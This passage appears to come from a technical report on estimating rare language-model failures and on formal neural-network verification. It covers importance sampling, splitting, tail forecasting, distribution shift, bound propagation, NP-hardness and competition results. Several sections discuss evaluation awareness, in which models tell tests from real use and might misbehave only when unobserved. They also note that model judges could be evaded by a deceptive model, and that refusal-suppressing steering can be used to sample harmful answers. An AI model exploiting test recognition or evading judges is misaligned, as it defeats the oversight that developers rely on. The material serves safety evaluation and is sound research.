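Engineers drew opposite lessons from these arguments. According to the 2011 retrospective, some rejected probabilities for design faults, while others cited the infeasibility of demonstrating 10^(−9) to defend certification without numbers. The split also appears within IEC 61508, a standard for safety-related electronics. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that one part of the standard highly recommends probabilistic testing for the most critical class of software, while another describes ultra-high reliability as very difficult to demonstrate this way. Littlewood and Strigini deny having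 set any fixed numerical limit. They note that cheap computers now make very long simulated tests possible, which shifts the doubt to whether the test equipment and the method of judging results can be trusted.

### Making rare failures common

If a tester knows roughly where failures occur, importance sampling can give a precise estimate of the failure rate from fewer runs. The tester draws inputs from a distribution Q that makes failures more common, and weights each result by P(x)/Q(x), where P is the original distribution. If a troublesome value appears in 1% of ordinary inputs and in half of those drawn from Q, each failure it causes counts as one fiftieth of a failure. The expected value of the weighted average equals the true failure rate as long as Q can produce every failing input.

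Kim and colleagues learned Q by generating about 100,000 variants of each of nine arithmetic problems, running three small language models on them, and repeatedly shifting Q towards the names and numbers that appeared in wrong answers. In the best case, this matched the precision of uniform sampling with 156 times fewer runs. Most reductions were by a factor of about one to ten, and there was almost no reduction where failures were spread widely.

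The method needs failures to start. If the first rounds contain none, Q stays uniform and the bound shrinks as 1/N, as in plain testing. Kim and colleagues found no failures in a million runs for several pairs of models and problems, so they could report only an upper limit of 5.3 × 10^(−6) for these. This is higher than 3/N because they used a stricter confidence level. A Q adapted to one kind of failure can also make another kind harder to find. In some of their settings, only 10% of the final samples were certain to come from the original distribution, so an unknown failure elsewhere could be up to ten times less likely to turn up than in plain testing.

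*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) studies how a model's answers to the same request vary. It tests five models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When 10,000 answers were randomly sampled per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

To reduce the number of samples needed, they made an unsafe copy of each model by adding a vector to its internal values to make it less likely to refuse. They sampled from the copy and weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. This matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, though it requires access to the model's weights. The brute-force check used 10,000 samples per request, so it provides little evidence about rates far below 10^(−4). Some of the paper's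 estimates are as low as 5 × 10^(−12), and these depend on the weighting alone.

Multilevel splitting, also known as subset simulation, approaches a rare event in stages. The tester first finds the most severe tenth of the results, then generates new inputs near the ones that caused them and keeps only those whose results are at least as severe. The most severe tenth of these results sets the threshold for the next stage. Nine such stages reach an event with probability 10^(−9). At 1,000 runs per stage, this takes 9,000 runs instead of billions.

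*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) applied the method to 12 language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Severity was measured by the length of a response or, for the ten open models, also by how repetitive it was. As few as 200 runs were enough for an estimate. The prompts were strings of tokens obtained from random points in another model's vocabulary space, so Eshra and colleagues present the results as reference measures for comparing models and warn against reading them as rates in actual use.

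Splitting works only when results get gradually worse on the way to a failure. Response length has this property, but the one-input spike does not, so if a sampler has missed the spike, its results don't indicate which inputs to try next. Importance sampling and splitting can therefore give estimates that are far too low without any sign of the error. This is one reason researchers have tried to estimate rare behaviour from a model's weights without sampling.

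### Extrapolating from the worst queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures too rare to appear in a limited test set. For each query they measured an elicitation probability p, the chance that a randomly sampled answer from the model shows the unwanted behaviour. This is more informative than a pass or fail because it distinguishes a query with p = 0.001 from one with p = 10^(−9), even if both pass when tested once.

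The method converts each p to a score, −log(−log p), and takes the ten highest. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for many distributions, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly linearly as the score rises. The method fits a line to these ten scores and extends it to forecast the worst p among more queries. On that line, every tenfold increase in queries multiplies −log p for the worst query by the same factor. If the worst p is 10^(−9) among 100 queries and 10^(−6) among 1,000, the factor is two thirds, so the forecast is 10^(−4) for 10,000 queries and about 0.002 for 100,000.

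To test this, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000, using two Claude models and their base versions. For efficiency, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Their average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or about a factor of 50, compared with 2.4 for a method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell-curve method.

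A smaller experiment counted any answer containing a key term for the substance. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether at least one query would produce such an answer more than half the time. These results can help decide where to look for problems, but they fall far short of a guarantee. The largest extrapolation covered three orders of magnitude, while going from a thousand test queries to a billion real ones would cover six, and ten scores are too few to show whether the line bends further out.

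Angell and colleagues estimated the risk of any harmful answer, rather than of the fixed sentence. They used 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the highest risk among the rest, and the predictions were close. Both research groups assumed that later queries come from the same distribution as earlier ones.

### When the bound stops applying

Every bound in this section refers to D, the distribution that produced the test inputs. Suppose a model has a failure rate of at most 10^(−6) under D, but in use a fraction η of the inputs comes from somewhere else, where the model fails with probability q. The new failure rate is

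(1 − η)p + ηq.

If one input in a thousand is of the new kind and the model fails on a tenth of those, the overall failure rate is about 10^(−4), a hundred times the bound. To keep the overall rate below 2 × 10^(−6) whatever the failure rate q on the new inputs, they must make up no more than about one in a million inputs. Confirming that they are this rare takes millions of samples from actual use.

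Ordinary rewording can produce such a shift. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Angell and colleagues estimated that the model Phi-4 gives a harmful answer with probability 9.3 × 10^(−7). They then had another model paraphrase the request 25 times without trying to defeat the safeguards, and the worst paraphrase had a 0.19 probability of getting a harmful answer. If one user in a thousand chose that wording, the overall rate of harmful answers would rise about two hundredfold.

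Testing still gives a bound after the distribution shifts if no input becomes more than k times as likely as it was under D, since the failure rate then rises by a factor of at most k. However, when an input has many components, k can be large even if the distribution of each component changes little. Suppose a picture has 784 independent pixels and the shift makes one value of each pixel 1% more likely. The picture with all of those values becomes 1.01^784, or about 2,400, times as likely, and the guaranteed bound rises from 10^(−6) to 0.0024. The dimension d therefore affects the guarantee once the distribution can shift, although it had no effect on the number of tests needed. The analyst can keep the distribution fixed only by also controlling the randomness in use, as in randomized smoothing.

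OpenAI has tested how well a developer can match D in practice. Researchers took real conversations with an earlier model, had a new model write the next reply, and compared its rate of misbehaviour with the rate after release (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned the model using its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Most of the large errors came from differences between the test software and the live service. With a perfect copy of the live service, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

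Even a perfect simulation is limited by its sample size. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of seeing it is about 10%, and finding no failures would only bound the rate at three per million, thirty times its true value.

The tests must also be independent. A million tests made up of 1,000 problems with 1,000 trivial variants each may count as only 1,000 tests if the model either passes or fails all variants of a problem. The bound is then 0.003 instead of 0.000003. This is a realistic concern, because failures in the arithmetic problems clustered around particular numbers. In conversations, an earlier turn can also affect a later one. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) therefore separates the failure probability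 of a task from the event rate per response, token or hour, and proposes models with hidden states or repeated events for interactions that don't behave like independent coin tosses.

The bound also depends on how reliably a human or automated judge recognises failures. It doubles if the judge misses half of them at random, and if the judge always misses one kind, tests that find no failures provide no bound on that kind. Williams and colleagues and Angell and colleagues both used language models as judges and warn that a deceptive model might evade detection.

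Finally, the model has to behave in tests as it does in use. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell test transcripts from real ones, it labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts in every group of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. In alignment tests, its written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real use. Replaying real conversations brought all such measures to within a factor of 2.6 of their level in real use. Recognising a test doesn't prove that a model acts differently in it, but a model that misbehaves only when it sees no sign of a test would pass any number of recognisable tests, and the 3/N bound would apply only to its behaviour in tests.

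A uniform bound on X doesn't depend on D, but to get one an analyst has to work from the weights.

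## How neural network verifiers work and why they slow down

A verifier proves that a network meets a specification on a set X of inputs by calculating with the whole set at once instead of running inputs one by one. This is easy if the network is linear on X, but each ReLU that is on for some inputs in X and off for others puts a bend in the function. Verifiers differ mainly in how they handle these bends.

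A network with two inputs and two ReLUs is enough to show how the main methods work:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1

*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) explains its method with nearly the same pair of neurons. Let z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂ be the inputs to the two ReLUs, and y₁ and y₂ their outputs. The function f reaches its maximum of 2 at (1, 0). Suppose the specification is f ≤ 2.5. It is true, but some of the methods below are too imprecise to prove it.

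### Exact encodings

One approach is to translate the question into constraints for a general-purpose solver. The constraints describe the input ranges, the weighted sums, the ReLUs and the negated specification, y₁ + y₂ > 2.5. Any solution is a counterexample, so the specification holds if the solver proves that no solution exists. All the constraints are linear except y = ReLU(z), which has two linear cases, either z ≥ 0 and y = z, or z ≤ 0 and y = 0.

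Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers combine a search over such choices with a method for solving linear inequalities. With n ReLUs, the search may have to try 2^n combinations. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reduces this work by postponing the choices. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear inequalities, and lets y and z temporarily violate y = ReLU(z). It then repairs one violated pair at a time, and splits the problem into two cases only after repairing the same pair five times.

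Reluplex was tested on networks with 300 ReLUs each, taken from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It solved all eight simple test problems within a four-hour limit, while the commercial optimiser Gurobi solved three. Of four general SMT solvers, two solved two problems each and two solved none.

The other common encoding is a mixed-integer program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, describe how to write a ReLU this way. For a neuron whose z lies between −2 and 2, it takes a switch t, which must be 0 or 1, and an extra variable s:

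z = y − s, 0 ≤ y ≤ 2(1 − t), 0 ≤ s ≤ 2t

When t = 0, s must be zero, so y = z and the neuron is on. When t = 1, y must be zero and the neuron is off. Maximising y₁ + y₂ under these constraints gives exactly 2. The constant 2 in the constraints comes from the range of z, so even this exact method needs bounds on each neuron before it can start.

### Interval bounds

The fastest way to get such bounds is interval arithmetic, which tracks the lowest and highest possible value of every neuron. In the example, z₁ and z₂ both lie between −2 and 2, so y₁ and y₂ lie between 0 and 2, and f lies between 0 and 4. This takes about as much computation as running the network twice. The result is sound, but 4 is too high to prove f ≤ 2.5. In fact, y₁ can reach 2 only if x₂ is 1, and y₂ only if x₂ is −1, so they can't both reach 2 at once. Interval arithmetic misses this because it treats the two neurons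 separately, even though both receive the same x₂.

The error can compound from layer to layer. For example, a layer might turn (a, b) into ((a + b)/√2, (a − b)/√2). Applying it twice gives back (a, b), but each application widens the intervals by a factor of √2. After 20 such layers, the outputs equal the inputs, and the interval bounds are 1,024 times too wide.

Matthew Mirman, Maximilian Baader and Martin Vechev proved in 2021 that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a true specification about those points that interval analysis can't prove.

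### Linear bounds

Linear bound propagation keeps track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. It replaces the bent ReLU with one straight line above it and one below. If z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the upper line is

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

which is (z + 2)/2 for both neurons in the example. Adding the two gives

f ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 + (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

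The x₂ terms cancel, which interval arithmetic could not achieve. The bound falls from 4 to 3, still above 2.5.

The lower line can be αz for any slope α between 0 and 1, and the choice can greatly affect the bound. With α = 1/2 for both neurons, f ≥ x₁, so f is at least −1. With α = 0, f is at least 0, which is its true minimum. Fast-Lin, introduced by Weng, Zhang and colleagues in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018), gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one, which here is 1/2. CROWN, introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018), picks the slope for each neuron separately and also covers smooth activation functions such as tanh. A later version, α-CROWN, tunes the slopes by gradient ascent. Every slope in the allowed range gives a true bound, so stopping the tuning early makes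 the result less precise but still sound.

In a deep network, CROWN works backwards from the output. It writes the output as a weighted sum of the last layer's ReLUs, replaces each ReLU with its upper or lower line depending on the sign of its weight, and repeats this for the layer before. This gives a linear function of the inputs, whose maximum over a box is easy to compute by setting each input to whichever end of its range makes the function larger. The lines depend on l and u, so CROWN must first find them for every neuron in the earlier layers, usually with the same procedure.

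A linear programming solver can do better by using both lower lines, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z, together with the upper line. The three lines enclose a triangle, so this is known as the triangle relaxation. The mixed-integer encoding reduces to the same triangle if the switch t may take any value between 0 and 1, because adding the constraints y ≤ z + 2t and y ≤ 2 − 2t gives the upper line, y ≤ (z + 2)/2. Linear programming is slower, however. According to Wang and colleagues, CROWN can be a few orders of magnitude faster because it runs well on graphics processors, while linear programming solvers are hard to parallelise on them.

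### Branch and bound

When the bound is too loose, a verifier can split the problem into cases and bound each one separately. This is branch and bound:

1. Bound f on the current case. If the bound meets the specification, the case is closed.
2. Otherwise, search the case for a counterexample. If there is one, the answer is "false".
3. If the search finds none, pick an undecided neuron and split the case in two, one with z ≥ 0 and one with z < 0. That ReLU is linear in both.
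4. Continue until every case is closed ("true") or time runs out ("unknown").

Splitting the example on z₁ closes one half immediately. For z₁ < 0, y₁ is zero, so f = y₂ ≤ 2. For z₁ ≥ 0, y₁ equals z₁, and the linear bound is

f ≤ x₁ + x₂ + (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1 ≤ 3.

This is no better than before, so the verifier splits this half on z₂. For z₂ < 0, f = x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2. For z₂ ≥ 0, f = 2x₁ ≤ 2. The bound is 2 in all three cases, which proves f ≤ 2.5 and gives the exact maximum.

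Once a verifier has split every undecided neuron, f is linear in each remaining case and a linear program gives an exact answer, so the method is complete. In practice, the verifier must close most cases long before that to succeed, and the order of the splits affects how soon they close. Wang and colleagues tested two rules for choosing the next neuron to split. One uses a quick estimate of how much each split would improve the bound. The other takes the first rule's top few candidates, computes the bounds that would result from splitting each, and picks the neuron with the greatest improvement.

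Splitting adds conditions that plain CROWN can't use. In the case with z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ < 0, f equals x₁ + x₂. CROWN minimises this over the whole square and gets −2, even though the case itself requires x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0. β-CROWN, the method of Wang and colleagues, subtracts a multiple of the quantity known to be non-negative:

f ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − β(x₁ + x₂) = (1 − β)(x₁ + x₂), for any β ≥ 0

For β between 0 and 1, the right-hand side is at least −2(1 − β), so β = 1 gives the correct minimum of 0. The method tunes β and the slopes α together by gradient ascent. It can also detect cases whose conditions contradict each other, so the verifier doesn't have to split them further. On a common set of image-classification problems, it was up to a thousand times faster than earlier branch-and-bound verifiers that used linear programming.

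The verifier α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, is built around this method. As Ladner and colleagues describe, it also uses cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that tighten the bounds, and can split activation functions other than ReLU. For smaller networks, it passes its bounds to a mixed-integer solver. If such a verifier runs out of time, the worst bound among its remaining cases still holds for all of X, so an interrupted run can give a valid bound on f even when it doesn't settle the specification.

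### From undecided neurons to cases

A neuron is undecided if its range includes both positive and negative values. Each undecided neuron can double the number of cases, so k of them can lead to 2^k cases. Neurons that stay on or off throughout X add no cases. If X is the smaller square within 0.25 of the point (0.75, 0), both z₁ and z₂ lie between 0.25 and 1.25, so both neurons are always on and f is 2x₁. Local robustness is therefore easier to prove for a small perturbation radius ε, and the work can grow quickly as ε increases.

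The number of inputs also matters, because it limits how many combinations of neuron states can occur. With two inputs, each neuron in the first layer switches along a straight line, and k lines divide the plane into at most 1 + k + k(k − 1)/2 regions, each with its own combination of states. For 300 neurons, that limit is 45,151. With five inputs, it is about 2 × 10^10. With 300 or more inputs, all 2^300 combinations can occur, or about 2 × 10^90. More inputs therefore make exact analysis harder, even with full access to the weights.

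One good bound can cover a huge number of cases, so having many cases doesn't always mean much work. For example, the function |x₁| + … + |x_k| has 2^k linear pieces when each xᵢ lies between −1 and 1. If each |xᵢ| is written as ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ), the linear relaxation gives the exact maximum, k, without any splits.

In other functions the bound errors add up. For example, the sum of k copies of f, each with its own two inputs, has a true maximum of 2k, but the linear relaxation gives a bound of 3k. To prove a limit of 2k + 0.5, the verifier has to separate all three cases of every copy. If any two cases of a copy stay joined, that copy has a bound of 3, which alone can raise the total to 2k + 1. The verifier therefore needs at least 3^k cases, or about 3.5 billion for 20 copies with only 40 neurons in total. Bounding each copy separately would take 60 cases, but this works only because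 the copies share no inputs, whereas all neurons in a fully connected layer share the same inputs.

Trained networks usually fall between these extremes. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10% of the neurons in an ACAS Xu network tightened the bounds enough to determine the state of all the others. For 300 neurons, this still allows up to 2^30 cases, or about a billion. Their first property is that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold when an intruder is far away and much slower. They proved it for 41 networks, with an average of about 37,000 splits and 2.7 hours per network, but the program ran out of time on four others.

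### The convex barrier

Tighter bounds would close cases sooner, but a method that treats each ReLU separately can tighten them only so far. In the example, x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and y₁ = y₂ = 1.5 satisfy every inequality in both triangles, so no method that relies only on those inequalities can prove a bound below 3.

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) showed that a large family of verifiers, including CROWN and Fast-Lin, cannot give tighter bounds than the linear program that uses the tightest convex relaxation of each layer's activation function. For ReLU, that relaxation is the triangle. The same limit applies to methods that solve the dual problem, which looks for the best multipliers on the constraints instead of the worst input.

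They then measured how much a verifier would gain by reaching the limit. Solving the linear programs exactly for networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs took more than 22 years of processor time. The exact solutions guaranteed that no counterexample exists within distances only slightly larger than those from a method that needs less computation. The nearest counterexamples an attack found were 1.5 to 5 times as far away as the exact solutions could guarantee. The attack may have missed closer ones, but a similar gap remained when they compared error rates with exact answers from a mixed-integer solver.

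*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past this limit while still relaxing one neuron at a time. It uses the range of each value that feeds a neuron, where the triangle uses only the range of their weighted sum. In the example, x₁ is at most 1, so

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) ≤ 1 + x₂ and ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂.

Adding these gives f ≤ 2, the exact maximum, without any splits. For deeper networks, the bound is rarely exact without splits, and according to the paper, finding the tightest relaxation of a whole network is no easier than the original verification problem.

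Another remedy is to relax several neurons together. For instance, y₁ + y₂ ≤ x₁ + 1 holds everywhere on the square, and it also gives f ≤ 2. Semidefinite programming, which works with products of neuron values, captures many such relationships but is very slow. Branch and bound avoids the barrier because every split replaces a triangle with an exact line. Wang and colleagues found that their verifier, when stopped early, proved robustness for more images than a semidefinite method in about a thousandth of the time. It also did better than several relaxations designed to break the barrier.

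### A Boolean formula inside a network

None of these improvements can make verification fast for every network unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. The proof turns a logic problem called 3-SAT into a network. A 3-SAT formula has v variables that can be true or false, and m clauses such as "A or B or not C". The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false makes every clause true. No known algorithm always does this in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the formula's length. If such an algorithm exists, then P = NP.

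To build the network, give each variable an input between 0 and 1, with 1 standing for true and 0 for false. The clause "A or B or not C" becomes one ReLU:

ReLU(1 − (a + b + (1 − c)))

If all inputs are 0 or 1, this is 1 when the clause is false and 0 when it is true. Inputs between 0 and 1 don't correspond to any assignment, so the network also needs a way to rule them out. For each input x, two more ReLUs compute

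ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) = |x − 1/2|,

which reaches 1/2 only when x is exactly 0 or 1. The output y adds up these terms for all inputs and subtracts all the clause ReLUs. It can never exceed v/2, and it equals v/2 exactly when the inputs form an assignment that makes the whole formula true. A verifier that can always decide whether y stays below v/2 can therefore solve any 3-SAT problem.

Sälzer and Lange use this construction, which has v inputs, 2v + m hidden units and one output. One of their formulas is

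(A or B or C) and (not A or B or not C) and (not B or C or D).

The resulting network has four inputs and 11 hidden units. With all inputs at zero, only the first clause is false, so y = 2 − 1 = 1. Setting B and C to 1 makes every clause true, and y reaches its maximum of 2.

The verification competition includes a benchmark of this kind called SAT ReLU. As Ladner and colleagues explain, its networks also have 2v + m hidden units but use two outputs. The first output is at least 1 when the formula is true. The second is positive when any input isn't 0 or 1, so the specification requires it to be at most zero. The formulas have up to 100 variables, and half of the 100 problems are satisfiable. Because the right answers are known, the benchmark can also reveal bugs in verifiers.

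Even a rough estimate of the maximum is hard to compute. Suppose the formula can't be satisfied, and let e be the total distance of the inputs from their nearest whole numbers. The terms |x − 1/2| then add up to v/2 − e. Rounding the inputs makes at least one clause false, so that clause's ReLU is 1, and undoing the rounding lowers it by at most e. So y is at most v/2 − e − max(1 − e, 0), which is at most v/2 − 1. When the formula can be satisfied, the maximum of y is exactly v/2, so any method that estimates the maximum to within 0.4 can tell the two cases apart.

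This also makes it hard to check how well a simple function approximates a network. The output y is never below −m. Let g be the constant halfway between −m and v/2 − 1/2, and let δ be half the distance between them. Then |y − g| ≤ δ holds for every input exactly when the formula can't be satisfied. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always check a claim about an approximation's uniform error, even when the approximation is a single number.

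Katz and colleagues reported in 2017 that finding a violating input is NP-complete, which means it is as hard as 3-SAT but no harder, up to polynomial factors. Sälzer and Lange found gaps in both halves of the proof. In the argument that the problem is as hard as 3-SAT, the method meant to exclude inputs between 0 and 1 excluded none of them. The argument that it is no harder assumed that a violating input can be written with a reasonable number of digits. They repaired the second gap by using the on-or-off state of every neuron as evidence that a violating input exists. With those states fixed, the network is linear, so a linear program can find a violating input if one exists.

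They also proved that the problem stays NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output, as in the construction above. It also stays NP-hard for networks with more layers when the weights and constants are limited to zero, one negative value and one positive value. But if the number of ReLUs is fixed, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, because the number of on-or-off combinations no longer grows.

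A counterexample is short and easy to check by running the network, but a proof that none exists may have to cover exponentially many cases. Most computer scientists doubt that every true specification has a short proof.

### Distances, counts and transformers

A user may want to know how far an input is from the nearest one that the network classifies differently. Weng and colleagues studied this problem with distance defined as the sum of the changes to all the input's values. They proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of about ln n (about 9 for 10,000 neurons) for every network with n neurons. Their proof encodes the set cover problem, which asks for the fewest sets that together contain every item on a list. But on small networks, with distance measured by the largest change to any one value, their Fast-Lin algorithm guaranteed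 a distance within a factor of two or three of the exact answer and ran over 10,000 times faster than Reluplex.

Measuring how much of X is unsafe is harder still. In the formula network, each input with y = v/2 is a different satisfying assignment, so counting these inputs means counting assignments. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) uses such a one-to-one match to prove that counting unsafe inputs is #P-complete. It is therefore among the hardest problems of counting solutions, and researchers believe these are harder than finding a single solution.

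One exact method keeps halving the input space until each part is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. For a two-input network on a grid with a spacing of 0.01, it found 8,951 unsafe points out of 10,201, or 87.7%. It calls a verifier at every step, so it quickly becomes impractical for larger networks.

Random sampling can easily estimate a share like 87.7%, but not a tiny one. If a formula with 100 variables has one satisfying assignment, only about one in 10^30 binary inputs is unsafe. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) notes that, unless P = NP, no deterministic polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate of the number of unsafe inputs even to within a constant factor. Such an algorithm would have to distinguish a count of zero from a count of one, which is enough to solve 3-SAT.

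Transformers add another difficulty because their inputs can vary in length. Rice's theorem, as Urban and Miné note, implies that no tool can correctly decide for every program whether it is correct. This limit does not apply to the ReLU networks discussed so far, because they have a fixed number of inputs and finitely many linear pieces. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies whether transformer encoders are exempt too. These encoders read a whole text and accept or reject it, and the problem is to decide whether a given encoder accepts at least one text. Checking a safety specification is at least as hard, since the encoder could be one that accepts exactly the texts that violate the specification.

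| Limits on the encoder | Difficulty of deciding whether it accepts any text |
|---|---|
| None | Undecidable |
| Numerical precision grows with the logarithm of text length | Undecidable |
| Text length at most n, with effort measured against n | NP-complete |
| Text length at most n, with effort measured against the number of digits in n | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Fixed numerical precision, repeating position codes | Decidable, in NEXPTIME |
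| Fixed numerical precision, any position codes | Decidable, NEXPTIME-hard |

"Undecidable" means that no algorithm can answer correctly for every encoder, however long it runs. The first two results hold for encoders that attend only to the highest-scoring positions and have rich enough position codes. NEXPTIME contains the problems whose solutions can take exponentially long to check. Its hardest problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, whether or not P = NP.

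Deployed models have a maximum text length and fixed precision, so the undecidability results don't apply to them directly. A verifier could in principle try every text, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^4,699 texts of 1,000 tokens. Sälzer and colleagues stress that their results concern methods that are both sound and complete. A verifier that may return "unknown" can still prove useful facts about a transformer, and bound propagation works on transformers too.

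### What worst-case hardness leaves open

The hardness theorems show that, if P and NP differ, every fast, exact method must fail on some networks. The proofs use networks with weights chosen to encode a puzzle, and they don't show that training produces similar networks. Solvers for logic formulas face the same worst case but often perform reasonably well in practice, as Katz and colleagues point out. The theorems also describe how computation grows with network size, so they can't show that a particular network of 10,000 neurons is impractical to verify.

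Moreover, two networks that compute the same function can differ greatly in how hard they are to verify. If z always lies between 0.25 and 1.25, ReLU(z) is always on and needs no splitting. But it also equals

ReLU(z − 0.75) − ReLU(0.75 − z) + 0.75,

which contains two undecided neurons. A tool called Relusplitter, which Ladner and colleagues describe, systematically turns decided neurons into undecided ones to create harder test problems with the same correct answers. The competition also includes two-level lattice networks, whose special structure allows fast verification algorithms. Training matters as well. Salman and colleagues report that an exact mixed-integer verifier was fast on networks trained with a linear relaxation in mind and much slower on normally trained ones.

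No theorem guarantees that trained networks are easy to verify, either. The problem remains NP-hard under restrictions mild enough that ordinary architectures satisfy them, and a network trained on a task that involves logical constraints could contain something close to a 3-SAT formula. We therefore have to run a verifier on a trained network to find out how long it takes.

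## What current verifiers have proved, and how often they err

The annual verification competition tests verifiers on trained networks under common rules. In 2026, the organisers ran 13 verifiers on 3,618 problems from 30 benchmarks (sets of related problems).

### Rules and results

Under the scoring rules that Ladner and colleagues describe, a tool earns 10 points for a correct "true" or "false", earns none for "unknown" or a timeout, and loses 150 for an incorrect result. Guessing therefore raises a tool's expected score only if the guess is right more than 15 times out of 16. The organisers scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, so the highest possible total across the regular track's 24 benchmarks is 2,400.

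Whoever proposes a benchmark sets a time limit for each problem, and the limits for one benchmark may total at most six hours. Each team picks one of three rented machines of equal cost. Ten of the 13 teams chose a machine with 32 virtual processors and a graphics card with 24 GB of memory.

| Tool | Score | Accepted "true" | Accepted "false" | Incorrect results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
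| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 2 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 0 | 955 |

α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the 3,373 problems in the regular track. Vibecheck came close, although Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. It combines known methods, such as bound propagation and mixed-integer programming, with a branch-and-bound solver for graphics cards that may be new.

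SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool for measuring how well simple methods work. It searches for a counterexample by following gradients, then attempts a proof with CROWN and α-CROWN, without splitting the problem into cases. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. The winner's additional methods, chiefly branch and bound on a graphics card, therefore help mostly with proofs.

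### Whole state spaces and single images

The 94% includes very different kinds of claims. If a model has a handful of inputs, a property can cover every state the system may be in, but if it has thousands, a property usually covers a small region around one image.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Parameters | Region covered by each property | α,β-CROWN: proved / violated / total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers (cersyve) | 2–6 | 1,000–4,000 | The whole bounded state space | 6 / 6 / 12 |
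| Two-level lattice networks | 2 | 17,000–67 million | The whole square from −2 to 2 | 20 / 12 / 32 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 13,000 | A range of flight situations | 139 / 47 / 186 |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 30 | 4,000 | A box around variants of one sentence | 418 / 662 / 1,080 |
| Vision transformers | 3,072 | 68,000–76,000 | Tiny changes to one image | 123 / 0 / 200 |
| Traffic signs | 2,700–12,000 | 0.9–1.7 million | Small changes to one image | 0 / 36 / 45 |
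| VGG-16 | 150,528 | 138 million | One pixel, up to all pixels, of one image | 18 / 0 / 18 |

The cersyve networks certify that a controller keeps a system safe. The verifier must prove that every state the network labels safe obeys the safety constraint, and that a system in one of these states will stay within them. Three tools settled all 12 problems. The lattice networks show that a proof can cover the whole input space even when a network has many parameters, since some have 67 million but only two inputs. A small network can still be difficult to verify. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved anything on a six-input benchmark for the stability of a drone controller, which uses a network of just 275 parameters.

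Verifiers have become much faster on the ACAS Xu benchmark. In 2017, Katz and colleagues needed an average of 2.7 hours per network to check one property. In 2026, three tools each solved all 186 problems, taking at most 116 seconds per problem, and α,β-CROWN took about two seconds on many of them.

For images, a single proof covers far more inputs than anyone could test but only a tiny part of the input space. The vision transformers classify 32-by-32-pixel images with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values in total, and each property allows every value to change by up to 1/255. If the values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, each can stay the same or move one step up or down, so one proof covers up to 3^3072, or more than 10^1,465, images. That is about one in 10^5,932 of all possible images.

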